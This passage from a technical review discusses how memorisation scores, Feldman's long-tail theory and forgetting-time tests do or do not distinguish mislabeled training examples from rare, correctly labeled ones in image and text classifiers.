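Most of these detection tests use random errors, while people tend to mislabel particular kinds of image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10N, which is CIFAR-10 relabeled by human annotators. It grouped similar images and compared the human errors in each group with artificial errors that depended only on the class. The patterns differed by more than chance would explain, so the human errors depended on what was in the image. When errors concentrate in groups of similar images, the dataset moves from case (c) towards case (e).

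*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports that models do substantially worse with human label errors than with random ones. Since collecting new human labels is expensive, the paper proposes a way to generate artificial errors that, like human ones, depend on the features of an image.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison, using text data. It ranks examples by the loss of a model that had not trained on them. This loss is a graded version of held-out accuracy, because it is high when the model gives the label a low probability. One task was to label each word in 1,827 tweets with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Experts had provided reference labels, and crowd workers had labeled the same words.

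Chong and colleagues made two versions of this dataset with human errors. In one, 5% of the labels came from annotators who disagreed with the reference label. The other used the majority vote of the crowd workers, which differed from the experts' label for 20.46% of the words. In each version, they checked as many of the top-ranked words as there were errors.

| Source of the errors | Share of labels wrong | Errors among the top-ranked words | Agreement with the noisy test labels | Agreement with the reference test labels |
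|---|---|---|---|---|
| dissenting annotators | 5% | 66% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| majority vote | 20.46% | 48% | 89.3% | 82.0% |

When the errors were scattered, the ranking found about 13 times as many errors as checking words at random would. When they came from a majority vote, it found only a little over twice as many as random checking, even though there were four times as many errors to find. The last two columns suggest why. The model trained with scattered errors was more accurate than its score on the noisy test labels indicated, because it mostly hadn't learned the errors. The predictions of the model trained on the majority vote matched the crowd's labels more often than the experts', so it had learned some of the crowd's mistakes.

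The losses followed the same pattern. Random errors had high losses, clearly separate from those of correct labels, while human errors had losses that overlapped with those of correct labels. Chong and colleagues found a similar overlap for real errors, confirmed by crowd workers, in IMDB film reviews. Their results concern fine-tuned language models and a single held-out loss, but the reason for the overlap applies equally to memorisation scores. If a model can learn an error from other examples, its held-out predictions will match the wrong label.

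The opposite mistake is also common. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning, the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used, to CIFAR-10 and compared the flagged images with records of how people labeled them. For more than 30% of the flagged images, human annotators showed no uncertainty. Many of these are probably false alarms, since people found the images easy and only the model had trouble with them.

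### How research practice blurs the two

Many researchers study memorisation by planting wrong labels in a dataset. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* lists tests with noisy labels as one of three main ways to measure how much a model memorises. The method is convenient because the researchers know which labels they changed, and a network can hardly predict a random label without memorising it. It also avoids the thousands of training runs that memorisation scores require. But planted errors mostly fall on ordinary pictures, and memorising them can't help a model classify new pictures, whereas memorising a rare correct example can.

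Ren and colleagues use both kinds of evidence to support a measure they call *escape noise*. This is the amount of random noise inside a network at which the network gives its original prediction for an example in only half of the runs. Average escape noise fell as they gave random labels to more of the training set, and on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 it correlated strongly with memorisation scores and C-scores. They conclude that it can measure how regular an example is with little compute. A measure could pass both checks without separating rare examples from mislabeled ones, because both kinds of example are irregular in this sense.

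Definitions blur the distinction too. Triantafillou and colleagues define atypical points as those from a low-density region of the data and give mislabeled examples as an instance. Their example is the cat labeled "chair", which can be a perfectly ordinary picture of a cat. The definition works only if the "point" is the picture and label together. The probability of the pair is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* given *x*)

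A rare, correctly labeled picture has a low first factor, because few pictures like it exist. A randomly mislabeled picture has a low second factor, because pictures like it seldom have that label. The product of the two factors can be equally small in both cases. With a systematic labeling error, neither factor has to be small, because similar pictures in the dataset usually have the same wrong label.

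Li and colleagues criticise the field for treating noise as a kind of atypicality. They trace this partly to the theoretical assumption that a learning algorithm can't reliably distinguish atypical examples from noise and outliers in small subpopulations, and so memorises them all. They argue that in practice people then apply the wrong remedy, either filtering out rare, valid examples as outliers or making altered copies of mislabeled examples to help the network learn them. Privacy methods that suppress the memorisation of noise can also remove rare examples that the model needs to treat small groups fairly.

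Unusually, Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested both rare and mislabeled examples. To find where in a network memorisation happens, they first gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels. The combined gradients of these images, which determine how the images change the network's parameters during training, were about as large as those of all the other images together. The two sets of gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for much of training.

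The researchers then reset one layer of a trained network at a time and retrained that layer on only the correctly labeled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network still predicted nearly all the planted wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. The final layers were generally not essential, which agrees with Feldman and Zhang's conclusion that most memorisation happens in earlier layers.

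They repeated these layer tests without planted errors, using images with C-scores below 0.5 as the memorised group, and got similar results. Although the typical images were much more numerous, the low-scoring images had gradients about as large in total, and no single layer stored them. After the researchers retrained any one layer on the typical images alone, the network still classified all the low-scoring ones correctly.

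This suggests that networks store rare examples and wrong labels in similar ways, which would help explain why the two can get similar memorisation scores. But the second group, images with low C-scores, also included naturally mislabeled and ambiguous images, which the researchers did not separate from the rare ones. The similarity could therefore partly reflect real label errors, although CIFAR-10 has few of these.

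The tests on individual neurons used only label errors added on purpose. Maini, Mozer and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for an image, one at a time, until the network's prediction changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off a whole channel at a time, which is a set of neurons that apply the same filter. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 neurons or channels for mislabeled images and 15.7 for the others. They suggest using a low count to find wrong labels, and this method gave an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors.

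In one experiment, researchers trained networks in which each image had its own small set of extra neurons, active only when the network trained on that image. After they switched off all these neurons, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images and from 99.9% to 90.8% on the other training images. Most of the supposedly correctly labeled images that the networks then got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset. So rare images may also depend on only a few neurons, and counting those neurons, like using memorisation scores, could fail to distinguish rare images from mislabeled ones.

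## When the training data cannot show whether a label is wrong

The horse and the deer photographed from directly above had the same memorisation score and almost the same predictions, yet only the deer was mislabeled. If the training set contains nothing else like them, even a better score could not tell them apart. Feldman's long-tail theory explains why a learning algorithm should fit such examples anyway. Having no evidence about a label in the data is a different problem from using a score that leaves out evidence the data do contain.

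### The argument for fitting every singleton

The theory has four premises:

1. The data come from many subpopulations, and the algorithm does not know in advance how common each one is.
2. Some subpopulations supply exactly one training example, a singleton.
3. The other examples do not reveal a singleton's label, so the algorithm can get it right only by memorising it.
4. One example cannot show whether its subpopulation will turn up again.

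Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures contains one rocking chair and one iron throne. Rocking chairs make up one in 50,000 pictures from this source, while nothing like the throne will ever appear again. With only one example of each, the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. If it memorises neither label, it will get future rocking chairs wrong. It should therefore memorise both, since memorising the throne's label won't help but does no harm.

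### The expected cost of a singleton

In Feldman's basic model, each subpopulation gets a frequency α, drawn at random from a list of possible frequencies and then rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. All members of a subpopulation share one label, and for now every label is correct. The chance that a group appears exactly once among *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(*n*−1). Averaging α with these chances as weights gives the expected frequency of a group that has appeared once:

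τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)]

E stands for the average over the possible frequencies. A model that gets a singleton wrong will also get the rest of its group wrong, so τ₁ is the expected cost of not fitting it. This leads to a lower bound on the error on new data:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

The full theorem adds similar terms for groups that appear twice or more. The lowest achievable error is usually well above zero, because even the best algorithm must guess the labels of groups missing from the training set. That algorithm fits every training example, and it doesn't need the list of frequencies to do so.

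Feldman illustrates this with only two frequencies. Half of the data come from *n*/2 groups of frequency 1/*n*, and the other half from *n*²/2 groups of frequency 1/*n*², which are outliers. Ignoring the rescaling, we can count the singletons of each kind:

- A group of frequency 1/*n* appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, so these groups supply about 0.18*n* singletons.
- A group of frequency 1/*n*² appears exactly once with probability of about 1/*n*, so these groups supply about 0.5*n* singletons.

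About 27% of the singletons therefore come from groups worth learning and 73% from outliers, which gives

τ₁ ≈ 0.27 × 1/*n* + 0.73 × 1/*n*² ≈ 0.27/*n*

With 50,000 training examples, there would be about 34,200 singletons. About 9,200 of them come from groups that together make up 18% of new data, and the other 25,000 come from groups that together make up one in 100,000 new examples. An algorithm given the group frequencies could ignore those 25,000 with almost no increase in error, but without the frequencies it can't distinguish them from the other 9,200. Feldman calculates that an algorithm that fits only half of this dataset has an error more than 13 percentage points above the lowest achievable. This matches the effect of leaving *n*/2 singletons unfitted, with each adding 0.27/*n* to the error.

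In the more realistic case, group frequencies follow Zipf's law, with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples. τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, five times the frequency of the rarest group (0.09/*n*). About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and their groups make up 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%, of new data. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that only guesses on these groups gets nine in ten of their members wrong, which adds about 7 points to the lowest achievable error of 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so it adds 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

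These losses in accuracy depend on having many groups with frequencies near 1/*n*, not just many singletons. Suppose that in a dataset of 50,000 examples, half of the data come from extreme outliers and every other group is common enough to supply at least 25 examples on average. Half of the examples would be singletons, almost all of them outliers. One of Feldman's lemmas implies that an algorithm that fitted none of the singletons would lose at most 1/*n* in accuracy.

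### From one example to its group

The analysis so far assumes that all members of a group are identical, but real photographs differ. A program could reach perfect training accuracy by storing the labels of the exact training pictures, without improving its predictions for new pictures. The theory therefore needs a further assumption, called *coupling*, that a model's predictions for a training example resemble its predictions for the rest of the group. If the coupling for singletons has strength λ₁, between 0 and 1, the increase in expected error from not fitting one becomes λ₁τ₁.

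A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if the members of each group are closer to each other than to any example outside the group. Feldman also proves strong coupling for some linear classifiers on data with very many features, but only argues that neural networks are likely to behave similarly. Feldman and Zhang later found matching training and test images, which supports this argument.

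When the other training data don't predict a singleton's label, a model can fit that label only if the example has a high memorisation score. Feldman calculates how much capping all scores at 0.5 would increase generalisation error, assuming ten classes, group frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and labels that can't be predicted from one group to the next.

| Groups | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
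|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The cap reduces accuracy more when there are fewer examples per group. If one dataset combined the populations in the first two rows, the smaller population would lose more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one under the same cap.

Later theory extends the argument beyond labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. With only one example of a group, an algorithm can't determine which details the whole group shares, so it has to keep them all. Li and colleagues caution that this result assumes extreme data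 in which groups with only one example play a central part, and that its extension to groups with several examples is unclear.

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove that, for several simple two-class problems, a model trained on fewer examples must retain more information about them. With more examples, the algorithm can average out their individual peculiarities. In long-tailed data, each rare group is in effect a small learning problem with too few examples to average them out.

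### Fitting a label that may be wrong

When labels can be wrong, fitting a singleton is a bet that its given label is also right for future members of its group. Feldman shows that this is the best bet as long as the given label remains the most probable one after taking all the training data into account. The cost of not fitting the singleton is then at least τ₁ multiplied by a confidence margin:

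margin = max(0, P[given label is correct] − P[most probable alternative is correct])

(The preprint prints "min" instead of "max". The margin could then never be positive, and the bound would say nothing, so the argument needs "max".)

A label can be the most likely class for an example and still probably be wrong. Suppose there are ten classes, the other data contain no information about a singleton's class, and annotators choose its label at random 90% of the time and correctly otherwise. The given label is then correct with probability 0.19, and each of the other nine classes is correct with probability 0.09. Fitting the given label is still the best choice, although 81% of such labels are wrong. The theory can therefore justify memorising a label without justifying leaving it uncorrected in the dataset.

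The other data often provide some evidence of whether a label is wrong. In the earlier invented example, 90% of the held-out networks classified a spotted foal as a deer and 4% correctly classified it as a horse. If we treat these shares as probabilities, we can combine them with an assumed rate of label errors to calculate the chance that the given label, "horse", is correct.

| Horse | Deer | Label errors | Chance that "horse" is correct |
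|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 5%, random | 95% |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 5%, random | 88% |
| 0.004 | 0.99 | 5%, random | 41% |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 30%, random | 47% |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% of deer, all labeled "horse" | 46% |

"Horse" is the most probable label in the first two rows, so the network should fit it. In the other three, "deer" is more probable. The second and last rows have the same predictions and error rate, but the network should fit the "horse" label only in the second. When errors are random, only one mislabeled deer in nine gets the label "horse", so that label is strong evidence for a horse. It is much weaker evidence if annotators mistake deer for horses in particular.

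This calculation is reliable only if the networks' probabilities are. The picture does show a foal, so in the last three rows the evidence would favour the wrong answer. Networks are often overconfident about unusual pictures, and these are the pictures for which we most need reliable probabilities to judge whether a label is wrong.

Wrong labels are easier to identify in a common group. If 95 of 100 similar deer have the label "deer" and five have the label "horse", there is little doubt that the five are wrong. Feldman points out that memorising them is unnecessary and can be harmful, because the network may then classify similar deer as horses. The theory explains why algorithms tuned for long-tailed data fit nearly everything, but it doesn't imply that fitting every wrong label is useful.

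### Missing evidence and discarded evidence

Usynin and colleagues conclude from the theory that mislabeled examples are "statistically indistinguishable" from useful examples of rare subpopulations during training. Feldman makes the narrower claim that a single example can't show whether its group is merely atypical or an outlier. That claim concerns whether the group will appear again, and it holds even if every label is correct. Whether we can detect a wrong label is a separate question, and the answer depends on the rest of the dataset.

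| Similar training examples | Score of a mislabeled example | Can the labels reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| many, nearly all correctly labeled | high | yes |
| one, correctly labeled | usually high | only that the two labels conflict |
| none | high | no |
| many, half with the same wrong label | about 0.5 | no |
| many, most with the same wrong label | low | no, the correct labels look wrong |

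In the first row, the held-out networks' full predictions contain evidence about whether the label is wrong, but the score doesn't include it. In the third row, a correctly labeled singleton could produce exactly the same results, so they contain no such evidence. Only new information would help, such as another picture from the group or an identification by someone who recognises the animal.

Li and colleagues object to treating noise as a kind of atypicality. Their objection applies to singletons, but Feldman explicitly treats wrong labels in common groups separately. Li and colleagues also warn that memorisation may do harm when the noise rate is high. This is compatible with Feldman's theory, because the confidence margin then shrinks to zero for many examples.

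*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey of detection methods, similarly sorts the data by how many similar examples there are and whether their labels agree. Where a few similar examples have labels from two classes, it finds that a mislabeled example is difficult to tell from a useful exception using the data alone. Where many similar examples are split equally between two classes, it advises treating none of them as mislabeled. This rule is sensible for a detector, but half of the labels may still be wrong, as in the mixed CIFAR-10 classes that Ren and colleagues created.

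Evidence about whether a label is wrong can be missing even when examples are plentiful. Suppose that 10% of the animals labeled "horse" in a dataset have antlers. The people who built the dataset may have defined "horse" broadly, so that every label is correct, or the antlered animals may be mislabeled deer. The data would look the same either way, so even millions more pictures from the same source wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) explains that when errors depend only on the true class, nobody can work out from the noisy labels alone how many are wrong or what the true classes look like without further assumptions. Showing that two different truths would lead to the same observations is a standard way to prove that a learning problem is impossible, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification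 Under Label Noise* (2026) calls the method of induced distributions.

Labels from more annotators can supply the missing evidence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews proofs that we can recover annotators' error rates without knowing any correct labels, if at least three of them label enough of the same examples. In the simplest case, there are two equally common classes, and three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both. If their errors are independent, the three pairs of annotators agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the examples. These three rates are enough to solve for the three accuracies if the annotators do better than chance, whereas two annotators would give only one rate for two unknowns. The method fails if the annotators share a misconception, because they then agree on the wrong label and appear accurate.

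### Small groups

Most rare groups that matter for accuracy appear more than once in the training data, but not often. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extends Feldman's model to groups that appear *l* times, where each appearance has an independent chance of a wrong label. Memorising wrong labels does more damage in larger groups because more of the new data comes from them. Errors in larger groups are also easier to fix, but standard corrections can do further harm in small groups.

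*Loss correction*, for example, uses a known error rate to adjust what the network learns. Suppose there are two classes, the error rate is 20%, and two of the three labels in a group of pictures are correct. A network that memorises all three labels will give the correct answer for this group about 67% of the time. Loss correction changes a share *s* of correct answers to (*s* − 0.2)/0.6, which raises the figure to 78%. If only one label is correct, the same formula lowers it from 33% to 22%.

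The correction thus strengthens whichever label is in the majority. With an error rate of 20%, most of the labels are wrong in about 10% of groups of three but only 0.4% of groups of fifteen. Liu proves that the chance of the correction helping approaches certainty as the group grows, and that the chance of it doing harm is substantial when the group is small. The correction does nothing for a singleton, because its only label is the majority label whether it is right or wrong.

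Liu regards *label smoothing* as safer for small groups. It replaces each label with a mixture that gives some weight to every class, so the network is not trained to put all its probability on a label that might be wrong. This limits the damage from a mislabeled singleton, but it weakens a correct label just as much, because the method cannot distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

These results assume that errors within a group are independent and that correct labels are in the majority on average. If annotators label most moose "horse", a larger group only strengthens the wrong answer. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces *relative signal strength*, which measures how much the noisy labels for each input reveal about the correct one. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help when the most common noisy label is wrong.

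Liu thinks rare examples may also have higher error rates because they are harder to recognise. Feldman likewise holds that errors in benchmarks mainly affect atypical examples, but relies on low noise to argue that fitting these examples is best. The two points are in tension because the error rate can be low overall but high among singletons. Suppose that 17% of a dataset are singletons, as in the Zipf example, and that all label errors fall on them. An overall error rate of 3.3%, the average that Northcutt and colleagues estimated, would mean that 19% of the singletons are mislabeled. At the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set, 71% would be mislabeled, so a singleton's label would have a 29% chance of being correct. That label would still be more likely than any alternative if the errors were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, but not if most of them came from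 one common confusion.

### Shared features and outside knowledge

The premise that other examples don't reveal a singleton's label is too strong for many real pictures. A rocking chair has a seat and a back like other chairs, so a network may recognise it without having seen one. The picture would then have a low memorisation score if labelled correctly, and a wrong label would conflict with the network's prediction. Feldman's model can allow for this by giving the algorithm prior expectations about labels, such as that a group similar to two known groups probably has the same label as one of them. The theory requires only that the labels of a significant share of the groups remain unpredictable.

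*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) divides each example into a pattern common to its class and a remainder specific to that example, and defines an example as long-tailed if its remainder is extreme. A strangely written 3 can then be in the tail even if it belongs to no group of similar 3s, and the network still has to memorise it.

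Shared features can't always show whether a label is wrong. The linear model of Zhou and colleagues can work out an unfamiliar symbol's value from a single sum, but if that sum has the wrong label, nothing else in the training data contradicts the resulting value. A second sum with the same symbol would reveal a conflict, though not which label was wrong. With further examples, the bound on the expected squared error in the symbol's value shrinks roughly in proportion to their number.

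Knowledge from outside the dataset can have the same effect as more examples. A model already trained on millions of other photographs may have seen many horses from above, so it can recognise the only such picture in a new dataset and flag the label "deer" as a probable error. Outside knowledge can also help estimate how often a kind of example will recur. Anyone familiar with furniture knows that rocking chairs will turn up again and iron thrones probably won't. Whether a learner can tell from the training data that a label is wrong therefore depends on what it already knows. But a pretrained model may have learned the same mistakes from its earlier data. If that data also called domestic ferrets black-footed ferrets, the model's agreement with the given label would not be evidence that the label is correct.

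## Forgetting after training on new data as a test for wrong labels

A wrong label on an ordinary picture conflicts with the labels of many similar pictures, while nothing in the data conflicts with the label of a singleton. Maini and colleagues use this difference to separate the two. They train a network on half of a dataset, continue training it on the other half, and record how soon it stops predicting each first-half example's given label. They proposed this because earlier measures, including learning speed and the prediction flip, give similar values to examples that are hard for different reasons.

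### Learning time and forgetting time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it fits every given label.
3. Continue training the same network on B until it fits those labels too.
4. After every epoch of both steps, record the network's prediction for each example in A.

*First-split learning time* is the epoch of step 2 from which the network always returns an example's given label. *Second-split forgetting time* is the epoch of step 3 from which it never returns that label again. Both definitions ignore temporary changes. If a network returns a picture's given label in epoch 4 of step 2, loses it in epoch 5 and returns it in every epoch from 6 onwards, the learning time is 6. If it then loses the label in epoch 2 of step 3, recovers it in epoch 3 and never returns it after that, the forgetting time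 is 4. An example that keeps its label to the end of step 3 has no forgetting time.

To score B as well, a second network has to train on the halves in reverse order. The test therefore takes about twice as much compute as training one network on the whole dataset.

A conference poster by Maini and colleagues sums up the pattern they found:

| Kind of example | When networks learn it | When they forget it |
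|---|---|---|
| typical | early | never |
| complex | late | never |
| rare | late | late |
| mislabeled | late | early |

Learning time separates only the first row from the rest. Forgetting time is meant to separate the last row from the others.

### How new data overturn a wrong label

Maini and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model that chooses between two classes, coded as +1 and −1. Every example belongs to a group, and each group has its own *k* features with an average value of μ. Everything else in the input is random noise. The model computes a weighted sum of the features. An example's *margin* is this sum multiplied by its given label, so it is positive when the model predicts that label.

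Each training step adds a little of every new example to the weights, multiplied by that example's label. A new example therefore changes the margin of an old one only as far as the two have features in common. After a first training of *T* steps, the mislabeled example and the rare one both have margins of about log *T*. During the second training, the margins become

mislabeled: log *T* − *k*μ²*B* + noise

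rare: log *T* + noise

*B* is the total weight that the second training has given to new examples from the mislabeled example's true group. It starts at 0 and can only grow.

Suppose an ordinary deer labeled "horse" and a correctly labeled horse seen from above both start with a margin of 4. If the new deer images lower the first margin by 2 per epoch, the margins after four epochs are −4 and about 4. The model then predicts "deer" for the first image and still predicts "horse" for the second. Maini and colleagues prove that such a point in training exists with high probability. In their proof, the separation is best when the new data lower the mislabeled example's margin by about twice its starting value, as they do here.

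If training on new data goes on forever, the model eventually forgets both the mislabeled example and the rare one. It predicts the true label for the mislabeled example, but its prediction for the rare example becomes random because noise overwhelms the margin. Forgetting time doesn't capture this difference because it measures only when the model loses the old label. The model does not forget complex examples, which have weaker features in this analysis, because new members of their group support the correct label.

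The proof makes strong assumptions. Groups have no features in common, the first half of the data contains one rare example and one mislabeled example from a common group, and the second half contains neither. The number of input features must also exceed the square of the number of examples, so 25,000 examples would require more than 600 million features, but a CIFAR image has only 3,072. The theory is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a prediction of how well the test will work on photographs.

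The assumption of an error-free second half matters least when errors are random. Maini and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the examples in each half in their experiments. Out of every 100 new deer, about 90 are then labeled "deer" and only one is labeled "horse", so training still pushes the model strongly towards the right answer. The assumption of unrelated groups matters more, since real pictures from different groups often look alike.

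### Tests of each kind of hardness

In a ten-class simulation using the same groups, networks forgot the mislabeled examples quickly, forgot the rare ones slowly and never forgot the complex ones, as the theory predicts.

Maini and colleagues then tried to isolate each kind of hardness in real images. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, the network learned many mislabeled and correctly labeled images at the same time. During the second training, on new data, it quickly forgot the mislabeled images but never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

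To study complexity, they combined four MNIST digits with four CIFAR-10 classes and gave each digit the same label as one of the classes, so that "0" stood for both the digit 0 and an airplane. They again mislabeled 10% of the images. The network learned many of the correctly labeled photographs as slowly as the mislabeled images, but forgetting time separated the two groups well.

Rarity was harder to isolate. Maini and colleagues first used existing annotations of how people and buses appear in photographs, such as a bus seen from behind, but found no strong link between how common a view was and how fast the network learned it. Some rare views may be easy to learn. They then built a long-tailed dataset from CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as trees. Within each broad class, they kept 500 images of one subclass, 250 of the next, and so on down to about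 31. The network had to predict only the broad class. Across 20 random versions of the dataset, learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly depended on it.

The experiment shows that forgetting time does not simply measure group size, but it is a weak test of the claim about rare examples. After the split, even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, so the second training set still contained images similar to those in the first. In the theory, the second set contains nothing similar to a rare example. The dataset also had no planted errors, so unlike the simulation, the experiment could not directly test whether the network forgets a wrong label before a rare correct one.

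### Detecting planted errors

Maini and colleagues also measured how well forgetting time finds random errors in 10% of the labels of five datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. Cumulative accuracy counts the epochs in which the network predicts the given label, and cumulative confidence adds up the probability it assigns to that label in each epoch. The table gives the AUC of each measure.

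| Dataset | Learning time | Cumulative accuracy, first training | Cumulative confidence, first training | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

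In these results, forgetting time outperforms the alternatives only on Imagenette, not on every dataset as stated in the paper's caption. Cumulative confidence is better on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy is better on the other three datasets. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.58 to 0.90 for first-training measures on CIFAR-10, which leaves out the 0.947 for cumulative confidence.

The combined ranking gives a stronger result, with the highest AUC on four datasets and a tie for the highest on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, its AUC is 0.061 higher than that of forgetting time. Forgetting therefore adds information that learning speed lacks. The count of forgetting events during ordinary training did worst, with an AUC of 0.300 on CIFAR-100, where a random ranking would get 0.5. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks often learn mislabeled examples so late that they have little time to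 forget them again.

We can't tell from these figures whether forgetting time separates wrong labels from rare examples. By the earlier AUC calculation, forgetting time could reach its CIFAR-10 result even if it didn't distinguish mislabeled images from several thousand rare ones.

The paper also doesn't test the leave-one-out score, although the prediction flip is one of the measures it aims to improve on. The nearest comparison is with confident learning, the algorithm Northcutt and colleagues used, which relies on predictions from networks that did not train on the example. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors and got AUCs of 0.936 for forgetting time and 0.855 for confident learning. But Garg and colleagues had earlier measured 0.934 for confident learning on the same dataset with the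 same share of errors, so forgetting time may have no advantage over a well-run held-out test on this dataset.

### Removing the examples that networks forget first

Removing examples and retraining is a more direct way to tell rare examples from mislabeled ones, since losing useful rare examples should lower accuracy. Maini and colleagues removed growing numbers of CIFAR-10 training images and retrained the network. They compared removing the images the network forgot first, the images it learned last, and random images.

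When the data contained planted label errors, removing the images forgotten first raised test accuracy. Removing the images learned last did little better than random removal, although learning time has an AUC of 0.740 for finding the errors. Without planted errors, removing the images forgotten first lowered accuracy less than random removal did, while removing those learned last lowered it more than random removal.

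So the late-learned images include many that the network needs, and the early-forgotten ones are on average less useful than a random image. This is the paper's best evidence that filtering by forgetting time spares valuable rare examples in a real dataset. However, the result is an average, so it could still hold if a few useful rare images were among the first forgotten.

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 pictures from an image generator, labeled by a separate classifier, and then on real, correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Removing the generated pictures that the network forgot first raised accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set by as much as 10% for an older kind of generator, and by less than 2% for a diffusion model, whose pictures were probably closer to real ones. As Maini and colleagues point out, the measure based on forgetting time had an advantage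 because the real images provided information that the other measures lacked. In practice, someone with a small trusted dataset can use this method to check a larger one of doubtful quality.

### Where forgetting time should still fail

The mechanism makes predictions about the pictures in the earlier invented example of horses, deer and moose.

| Picture | Given label | Similar pictures in the new data | Expected forgetting | Result |
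|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse seen from above | horse (correct) | none | slow | rightly left alone |
| spotted foal among trees | horse (correct) | deer, labeled "deer" | fast | false alarm |
| ordinary deer | horse (wrong) | deer, labeled "deer" | fast | rightly flagged |
| deer seen from above | horse (wrong) | none | slow | missed |
| moose, where most moose have the label "horse" | horse (wrong) | moose, labeled "horse" | never | missed |
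| another moose in that dataset | deer (correct) | moose, labeled "horse" | fast | false alarm |

Forgetting time improves on the memorisation score only in the first row. The held-out networks' full predictions would also correct that row, and forgetting time uses much the same evidence, but from two networks instead of thousands.

In an appendix, Maini and colleagues repeated their simulation with the wrong labels placed on examples from rare groups instead of common ones. The network forgot the mislabeled examples about as slowly as the correctly labeled rare ones, and still mostly predicted their wrong labels when training ended. No choice of settings can fix this, because the new data contain almost nothing that contradicts the wrong labels. If Feldman is right that most real errors fall on atypical examples, the tests with random errors make the method look better than it would be in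 practice.

Very small groups pose a further problem, because the random split can put all of an example's relatives in the same half as the example. If a mislabeled picture has three correctly labeled relatives, one split out of eight will leave all three out of the second training. Averaging over several random splits would reduce this problem, though not for singletons.

False alarms like the foal also happen with real pictures. Maini and colleagues trained a network to separate horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10, and the images it forgot first included correctly labeled airplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. The network had been relying on the background, and the new data strengthened this reliance because most airplanes appear against the sky. Maini and colleagues present early forgetting as a way to discover misleading shortcuts, and it is a good one. But deleting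 the early-forgotten images as errors would strengthen the shortcut, as with the outdoor chairs.

The results for text also leave it unclear whether the test finds real labeling errors or only planted ones. Maini and colleagues list ten sentences from film reviews that a language model had forgotten by the third epoch, all of them mislabeled, such as "Lacks depth" with a positive label. They do not say whether these errors were in the original dataset or planted for the test. For CIFAR-10, they acknowledge that the network also forgets ambiguous images and images it had learned through misleading features.

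### Learning rates and repeat runs

Forgetting time depends on the learning rate of the second training, which sets how far each step changes the network. If the rate is very low, the network has enough spare capacity to fit the new half without losing the old labels, so nearly all examples look the same on this test. A very high rate can make training break down, and the network then loses correct and wrong labels alike. Maini and colleagues found that a rate similar to that of the first training usually works, across several network sizes and schedules for changing the rate, but for CIFAR-100 they used a rate ten times lower in the second training.

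The rate is hard to choose for a dataset whose errors are unknown. One could add random errors and pick the rate that detects them best, but this would tune the method to the easiest kind of error to detect.

Forgetting times from two random seeds had a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for learning times. Between two network designs, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, the correlation of forgetting times was only about 0.6, but it rose to more than 0.85 for the tenth of examples that the networks forgot soonest, which are the ones a reviewer would check. Forgetting time also worked with Adam, a popular training algorithm. Learning time is of little use with Adam because networks learn mislabeled and correctly labeled examples at nearly the same time.

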